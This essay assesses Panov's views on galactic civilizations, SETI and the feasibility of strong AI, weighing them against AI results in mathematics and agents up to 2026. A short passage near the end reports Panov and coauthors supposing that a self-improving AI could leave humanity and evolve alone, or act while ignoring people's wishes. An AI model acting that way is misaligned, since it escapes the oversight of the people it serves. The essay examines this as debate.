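Panov expects the messages to be mostly about biology, history, society, art and religion, because he thinks any civilization able to find them will already have done most of the physics and mathematics it can. This is hard to reconcile with his own account of the crisis. If research stalls because money runs out while questions remain, another civilization may have built an accelerator that ours could not afford, and its results would be extremely valuable. Panov does allow that some measurements would be useful, such as the distances to quasars and remote galaxies, obtained by observing them from widely separated places.

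### How many civilizations the scenario needs

The Drake equation, a standard estimate of the number of communicating civilizations in the Galaxy, can be reduced to

N = F × L

where F is the number of new ones that appear each year and L is the average time for which they communicate. Panov (2016), in *No-linear dynamics and phase transitions in the population of cosmic civilizations*, questions the usual assumption that L is a constant of nature. If contact helps civilizations survive, L depends on how many others there are.

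In *Dynamical Generalizations of the Drake Equation*, Panov (2017) works through an example in which an isolated civilization communicates for about 1,000 years and can reach others within about 400 light-years. Each contact lengthens its life and extends its range, which makes further contacts more likely. While F is low, the Galaxy has fewer than 2,000 civilizations and stays in what he calls the epoch of silence. When F reaches about 1.35 a year, the number of civilizations jumps roughly tenfold, and each has about ten partners on average. Since F has barely changed, the average civilization must now last about ten times as long. This state sustains itself, so F can fall back below 1.35 without ending it.

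Just before the jump, a civilization has about a 5 percent chance of finding a partner. A rough calculation gives a similar result. A sphere with a radius of 400 light-years fills about 1/30,000 of the Galaxy's disc, so if there are 1,350 civilizations, the average number within reach is about 0.05.

But 1.35 new civilizations a year is a very high rate. The Galaxy's roughly 100 to 400 billion stars formed over about 12 billion years, an average of about 8 to 33 a year, so between one star in 6 and one in 25 would have to produce a communicating civilization. Panov's values for range and natural lifetime are both assumptions, and a higher value for either would lower the threshold. His model also includes only civilizations that benefit from contact, although he recognizes that contact could shorten the communicating life of others.

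### Why the sky could still be silent

Even after the jump, there would be fewer than about 20,000 civilizations among at least 100 billion stars, or at most one for every five million. The astronomer Jason Wright (2021), in *SETI in 2020*, reports that Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded search, found no signals from more than 1,300 stars. A sample of that size would almost certainly include none of these civilizations.

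As part of his answer to the Fermi paradox, Panov argues that civilizations with limited energy would send narrow beams, which nobody outside the beam could detect. In his 2020 lecture *Проблема SETI* ("The Problem of SETI"), he calculates that sending one megawatt continuously to each of a million stars would take a terawatt, about a twentieth of the power humanity uses today. To reach a billion stars with the same terawatt, the beams would have to move from star to star, and each star would receive the signal for a thousandth of the time, or about nine hours a year. Breakthrough Listen's standard session observes each star for fifteen minutes, so astronomers could point a telescope at the right star and still detect nothing unless the beam returned very often.

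Existing searches have provided more evidence about far more powerful transmitters. Soviet surveys in the early 1970s looked for regular pulses sent in all directions from within about 3,300 light-years. They would have detected pulses with the energy of a strong solar flare, equal to about 200,000 years of human energy use, but found none. Panov concludes that searches so far provide no evidence about civilizations that use only a planet's worth of energy. He thinks astronomers would have to monitor about a million stars continuously with large radio telescopes to have a reasonable chance of finding one.

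His answer therefore depends on civilizations staying modest, which has long been disputed. *SETI in Russia, USSR and the post-Soviet space* (Gindilis and Gurvits, 2019) describes two Soviet views. Nikolai Kardashev thought civilizations could eventually use as much power as a whole galaxy emits. Vsevolod Troitsky argued that a civilization could not run such powerful transmitters without damaging the habitat around its star. Panov's scenario is much closer to Troitsky's view.

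The silence is equally consistent with our being alone. The astronomer Iosif Shklovsky presented that conclusion at a Soviet workshop in 1975. In Panov's summary, some civilizations should expand into space, and one that did could settle the Galaxy in about ten million years. A single exception to Panov's rule might therefore change what we see in the sky. Panov allows for rare exceptions. Civilizations that arose close together, for example in a star cluster, might make contact early and go on to undertake vast engineering projects. He has to assume that such cases are very rare or that their works are hard to see.

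A search on the scale he proposes would also need funding that he expects to shrink. The Allen Telescope Array in California has 42 of its planned 350 antennas, and Project Argus, which was meant to have 5,000 small radio telescopes around the world, never had more than 300. Panov expects people to pay for a serious search only once most of them recognize the information crisis, so he wants astronomers to prepare the methods now. But if science collapses as quickly as he fears, the public may recognize the crisis too late to pay for the search.

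### Exo-science

If a search succeeded, people would have to work out what the message meant. Panov calls this exo-science. He expects the opening to use simple mathematics and science and to explain how to find the rest. For harder passages, researchers would guess at a meaning, test the guess on other passages, and keep it if it worked, much as scientists form hypotheses and test them by experiment.

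The Soviet researcher Boris Panovkin concluded in the 1970s that civilizations could not make contact through communication channels because, he argued, no algorithm can, in general, match the concepts of one civilization to those of another. Panov replies that people can make guesses that no algorithm could reach. He doesn't need such a strong claim, because a particular message may still be readable even if no method works for every message.

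Ancient scripts suggest how hard it might be to decipher an interstellar message. Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B in 1952 and found that it recorded an early form of Greek. The related script Linear A remains undeciphered, partly because nobody has identified its language. An interstellar message would not be in a known language either, but its senders, unlike the scribes of ancient Crete, would be trying to make strangers understand it.

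Researchers could understand a message without knowing whether it was true. If it described a war that destroyed a distant civilization, they could test their translation against other passages, but they could not observe the war. Panov accepts that an element of belief would be unavoidable. Historians deal with a similar problem by comparing independent sources, but in the galactic cultural field, thousands of versions might descend from one original, so their agreement would prove little.

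The work could take many thousands of years. Panov considers this an advantage because a civilization that has stopped expanding needs a lasting source of new knowledge, though he thinks even this source would eventually run out.

Panov presents this as a scenario that may be wrong. The crisis in science could be milder than he supposes, or other crises could overshadow it. The galactic cultural field might be only a stage on the way to far more powerful civilizations than he describes, so he wants astronomers to look for large engineering works as well as narrow beams. Civilizations might also escape the information crisis in different ways, some through contact (the "communicative" way) and others through artificial intelligence (the "cybernetic" way).

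## Intelligent machines in Panov's account

Panov works out the cybernetic way in less detail than contact, but machines that could do research would widen Lem's channel without adding scientists. For years, though, he argued that there was no sign of the most capable such machines. He has given versions of the same talk since about 2012, and in the 2018 version he concluded that nothing then pointed to strong AI "in any foreseeable future".

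Panov's standard for strong AI is very high. In his fullest account, a 2013 paper in the Russian journal *Метафизика*, he starts with a machine at least equal to a human being in every intellectual function. Since people differ, he takes the highest level of each ability found in anyone, and concludes that strong AI must exceed the combined intellectual power of all people. That conclusion does not follow, because a machine could equal the best living mathematician and the best living translator and still achieve less than eight billion people working together.

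In his 2018 talk, Panov keeps the collective standard and lists free will and a universal capacity for understanding among the things computers had not yet matched. There is no agreed test for free will, so a sceptic could deny that strong AI existed whatever machines achieved. The cybernetic way out, however, requires only research results, which people working with good tools could also supply.

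### The case against Kurzweil

Panov's main target is Kurzweil, who expected strong AI once an affordable computer could match the processing power of all human brains combined. Kurzweil estimated the power of one brain as

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 10^2 signals per second = 10^16 operations per second

Ten billion people would together perform 10^26 operations a second. Kurzweil expected computers to reach that total in about 2045 under Moore's law, the rule that computing power doubles every year and a half to two years.

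Panov's best objection is that computing power is not enough if nobody knows how to program a mind. In 1975 Shklovsky predicted that machines would clearly surpass human reason once they had improved another few tens of thousands of times over. By 2018 the fastest computers had improved about ten billion times over, but Panov saw none that surpassed human reason. He also points to the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists have mapped all of them, and any computer is powerful enough to simulate them, yet the simulations he knew of reproduced only the movements of the worm's body. Researchers did not know how strong the connections between the neurons were, and they also had to model the body and its surroundings.

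This was a fair criticism of a forecast based on hardware. But Panov assumed that people would have to understand thinking before they could program it. The developers of language models instead train a network on enormous amounts of text, and this process determines billions of internal numbers that nobody writes by hand. With this method, more computing power produces better software. The 2018 slides mention deep learning, but Panov thought the existing methods might be insufficient in principle, and remarked that extrapolating zero into any future gives zero. In an earlier version of the talk, Panov described the field as stagnant and without new ideas.

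Panov also thinks Kurzweil may have underestimated the brain's computing power. Slime moulds have no nervous system, but after regular bursts of dry air they slow down just before the next one is due. An isolated crayfish neuron can also learn. Panov suggests that neurons process information internally, perhaps in microtubules, the protein tubes in a cell's skeleton. A neuron contains about 10^8 molecules of this protein, and each might switch between two shapes 10^7 times a second. That would give 10^15 operations a second for one neuron and 10^26 for one brain, as many as Kurzweil estimated for all of humanity.

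Panov presents this as a possibility that nobody has proved. The estimate treats every possible change of shape as a step in thinking. By the same generous count, a gram of silicon would perform more than 10^35 operations a second because its atoms vibrate. Even if the figure is right, it would delay Kurzweil's date by 50 to 66 years under Moore's law, since a factor of 10^10 is only about 33 doublings. A machine would need 10^26 operations a second only if it had to copy the brain step by step, and Panov's own point about software suggests that a better method might need far fewer.

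His third objection is that the brain may not be a classical computer. Kurzweil had dismissed quantum processing in the brain, quoting the physicist Seth Lloyd's remark that the brain is a hot, wet place. Quantum computers depend on coherence, a delicate relation between possible states that heat usually destroys. Panov replies that some quantum states are very robust. The two electrons in a helium atom, for instance, share a single quantum state up to about 25,000 degrees.

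But a helium atom is one small system, while a brain would have to keep a great many molecules coherent together. In *Importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes*, Max Tegmark (2000) calculated that microtubules would lose coherence in about 10^-13 seconds, a million times faster than one of Panov's switching steps. Scott Hagan, Stuart Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński (2002) replied with an estimate of 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds, which would be long enough. The philosopher David Dubrovsky (2017) objects that enzymes and other proteins constantly build, dismantle and regulate microtubules, so nothing inside them could be isolated well enough. He adds that the quantum theory of consciousness based on microtubules had gained no significant confirmation in more than twenty years.

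### Penrose's argument in four steps

That theory comes from the anaesthesiologist Hameroff and the British mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose. Panov relies even more on Penrose's argument that no computer can have all the abilities of a human mathematician. He compares this argument to the laws of thermodynamics, which rule out perpetual motion no matter how skilled the engineer is.

The argument starts from a result that Panov calls the Gödel–Turing theorem. Suppose a procedure A examines programs and stops only when it concludes that a program will run forever. Given a program's number, n, A examines what program n does when its input is n. A is itself a program, so it has a number, k. When A is given k, it examines its own run. If it stopped, it would have concluded that this run never stops, which would be false. So if A never reaches a false conclusion, the run goes on forever.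 A can never establish this, but we can by following the reasoning above.

In the second part of his 2018 talk, Panov sets out Penrose's argument like this:

1. Suppose that a computer has all the intellectual abilities of humanity.
2. Any mathematician can then use the Gödel–Turing theorem to construct a statement that the mathematician knows to be true but the computer cannot verify.
3. The mathematician therefore has an ability that the computer lacks.
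4. This contradicts the supposition, so no such computer can exist.

Adding the missing statement to the computer's program doesn't help, because the enlarged program is missing another statement of the same kind. Panov says that Penrose's claim that the brain is not a computer is no more an "opinion" than Pythagoras's theorem is.

### What the mathematician has to know

The second step is the weak point, because the construction shows only that the statement is true if the computer's reasoning is sound, meaning that it never leads to a false conclusion. A computer can prove this conditional as well as a person can. To conclude that the statement is true, the mathematician has to know that the computer is sound. In *Minds and Machines* (1960), Hilary Putnam made essentially this objection to an earlier version of the argument.

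Panov lists soundness among the conditions of the theorem, but he never shows how the mathematician could establish it. He argues that the program of any classical machine is knowable, since we could in principle read it by measuring the machine's complete state. But one can read a set of rules without knowing whether they are sound. The usual axioms of set theory fit on a page, yet nobody can prove that they are free of contradiction without assuming something stronger. Gottlob Frege knew every rule of the system on which he tried to base arithmetic, but he did not know that it contained a contradiction until Bertrand Russell pointed one out in 1902.

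Panov also puts the proof into the notation of logic, with P(x) meaning that a computer can reproduce the human method of reasoning x:

(∀x P(x) ⇒ ∃y ¬P(y)) ⇒ ¬∀x P(x)

In words, if assuming that a computer can reproduce every method implies that it cannot reproduce some method, then it cannot reproduce them all. The formula is certainly valid, but it does not establish whether the part in the first brackets is true, which is what the critics dispute.

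Penrose's more elaborate argument starts from mathematicians' confidence that their own methods are sound. David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, replied that this confidence itself produces the contradiction. People may be unable to know that they are sound. They may also be unsound, since mathematicians make mistakes, and the theorem sets no limit on a machine that is sometimes wrong and corrects itself later.

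Another problem is that Panov calls the machines finite automata and equates these with Turing machines, which, unlike finite automata, have unlimited memory. A machine with b bits of memory has only 2^b possible states. If it runs for more than 2^b steps without stopping, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. A larger computer can therefore always work out, in principle, whether it stops.

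Panov answers that science studies real things through idealized models. A Turing machine is a good model of a laptop for most purposes, but the comparison is fair only if we also idealize the mathematician by allowing unlimited time, paper and concentration. Real mathematicians could not carry out the construction for a sufficiently large program. Panov himself notes at the end of the paper in *Метафизика* that the required statement might be too large to construct anywhere in our universe, and asks whether this deprives the Gödel–Turing theorem of physical meaning. He left the question open in 2013, and his 2018 slides omit it.

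### A quantum way around the ban

Penrose concludes that the brain must use some undiscovered physics that no computer can simulate, perhaps connected with quantum gravity. He rules out ordinary quantum mechanics because a computer can, in principle, calculate its predictions. Panov doubts that this rules it out.

Panov gives the example of a quantum computer with 1,000 qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. Fully describing its state takes 2^1000 numbers, or about 10^300. Panov estimates that all the ordinary matter in the observable universe could store about 10^90 bits. Even storing one bit in every smallest meaningful cell of space would give fewer than 10^185. No possible classical computer could hold the description, so Panov calls such a system physically non-computable. If the brain is such a system, a classical computer could never simulate it, but a quantum computer might.

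A system isn't necessarily hard to simulate just because its full description is large. A full table of probabilities for 1,000 coin tosses also has 2^1000 entries, but a computer can easily simulate the tosses by producing random outcomes one at a time. Quantum systems are probably much harder to simulate because nobody has found an equally good shortcut for them in general.

Panov's compromise does not fit the argument it is meant to rescue. Penrose's reasoning concerns problems that no program can solve with any amount of time and memory. A quantum computer can solve some problems much faster than a classical one, but it cannot solve any that a Turing machine cannot. If Penrose's argument works, it therefore rules out strong AI on quantum computers too. If it fails, we have no reason from logic to think that a mind needs quantum physics. Panov admitted in 2013 that he was not sure which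 kind of computability matters here.

### Translators, secretaries and scientists

Panov supported his 2018 forecast with examples of what computers still could not do. He said that machine translation had barely improved since the early 1990s, but this was already out of date. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Yonghui Wu and colleagues, 2016) had reported that, on simple sentences, a neural network made an average of 60 percent fewer translation errors than Google's previous system. Language models are now routinely used for translation.

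He also asked why, 29 years after Microsoft Word appeared for Windows, there were still no intelligent robot secretaries. AI agents now do much of a secretary's work and a good deal that is harder. The Remote Labor Index measures how often their work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) reported 2.5 percent for the best agent, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

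The third example was Adam, a "robot scientist" that had formulated and tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes. In 2013 Panov dismissed such systems because, he argued, they only searched through combinations, and the programmer who set the problem supplied the creativity. He quoted the novelists Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, who wrote that fundamental ideas do not hang at the ends of logical chains. Panov added that automata can only walk along the chains.

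Mathematics in 2026 is strong evidence against this. In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. djbinder also found that counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim, made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. If AI only searched through combinations, one might expect most of its results to be counterexamples.

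These results overturn Panov's claim that nothing points towards strong AI, and his suggestion that existing methods had reached a dead end. They are also strong evidence against using his estimate of brain speed as a minimum requirement. A data centre with a million AI chips, each performing about 10^16 simple operations a second, reaches 10^22, which is a ten-thousandth of Panov's figure for a single brain.

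These results do not show that strong AI exists by Panov's definition, which is not met while humanity is still ahead in even one important ability. An agent that matches professionals on 41 percent of freelance projects still falls short of them on the other 59 percent. The new proofs do not refute Penrose either, since his argument concerns a special statement constructed for each machine, and the Riemann hypothesis is not one of those. They also do not show whether the brain uses quantum processes. But Panov reasoned by analogy from Penrose's special statements to a general human ability to produce new ideas, and that analogy now looks very weak.

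A brief search found no public comment by Panov on the language models released since 2022, so it is unclear whether he has changed his mind.

### The third arm of evolution

Panov had a more open-ended idea about machines even while he was arguing against strong AI. On one slide of his 2018 talk, he mentions two "arms" of evolution and asks whether there will be a third. *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*, by Panov, LePoire, Korotayev and Leonid Grinin, develops the question. It opens the yearbook *Evolution* (2022) and cites nothing later than 2021, so it was probably written before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Some fragments had already appeared in 2020.

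In Panov's account, one arm of evolution is the evolution of matter, which began very fast after the Big Bang and slowed as the universe cooled and formed galaxies, stars and planets. The other is the accelerating evolution of life and society. The account also raises the question of what will connect the second arm to the next.

They call a connection strongly conservative when the old level remains a working part of the new one. For example, atoms contain protons and electrons, and societies contain people. In a weakly conservative connection, the new level keeps much less of the old one. Stars made the heavy elements that planets and living things need, but those elements can now exist without the stars that made them.

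Strong AI would be able to improve itself, the authors argue, because people were able to create it and it surpasses people in everything. It could then leave and evolve alone, and humanity would be to it roughly what a dead star is to a planet. If strong AI is impossible, or if it exists but does not want to leave, human and machine intelligence will become parts of a single system. The authors write that this "actually already seems to be happening".

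Intelligence alone would not make a machine independent, because it would also need electricity, chip factories and mines, most of which people run today. An AI could, however, act on its own without surpassing humanity in every respect. A system that wrote worse novels than people might still be able to run a power station. The choice between complete separation and a shared system therefore leaves out many cases, including machines that depend on people for some things and ignore their wishes in others. The authors do not discuss whether an AI that left would keep the restraints on technology that Panov considers necessary for survival.

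For now, the idea of a shared human-machine system describes research fairly well. In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. In a note on the paper, Vassilevska Williams explained that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened. Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev, writing in 2025, expect this kind of symbiosis to become the leading force in every field. They estimate that the period in which humanity's course is decided will last 15 to 20 years.

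This is also the most plausible form of the cybernetic way out of the information crisis. It works best in mathematics, where a researcher needs little equipment and a computer can check the proof. It would help less with the shortage of resources. An AI might design a better particle accelerator, but someone would still have to pay for it. The AI also uses chips and electricity, which a civilization with a fixed energy supply would have to take from something else.

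The paper also leaves open whether the third arm will slow down again, as the evolution of matter did. The recent pace in mathematics looks like acceleration, since 32 major problems were solved in six months, a rate of 64 a year, and the previous record for a year was four. But 68 problems remain on djbinder's list, and at that rate they would last about thirteen months. After that, the pace would depend on how quickly people and machines could find new questions worth asking.
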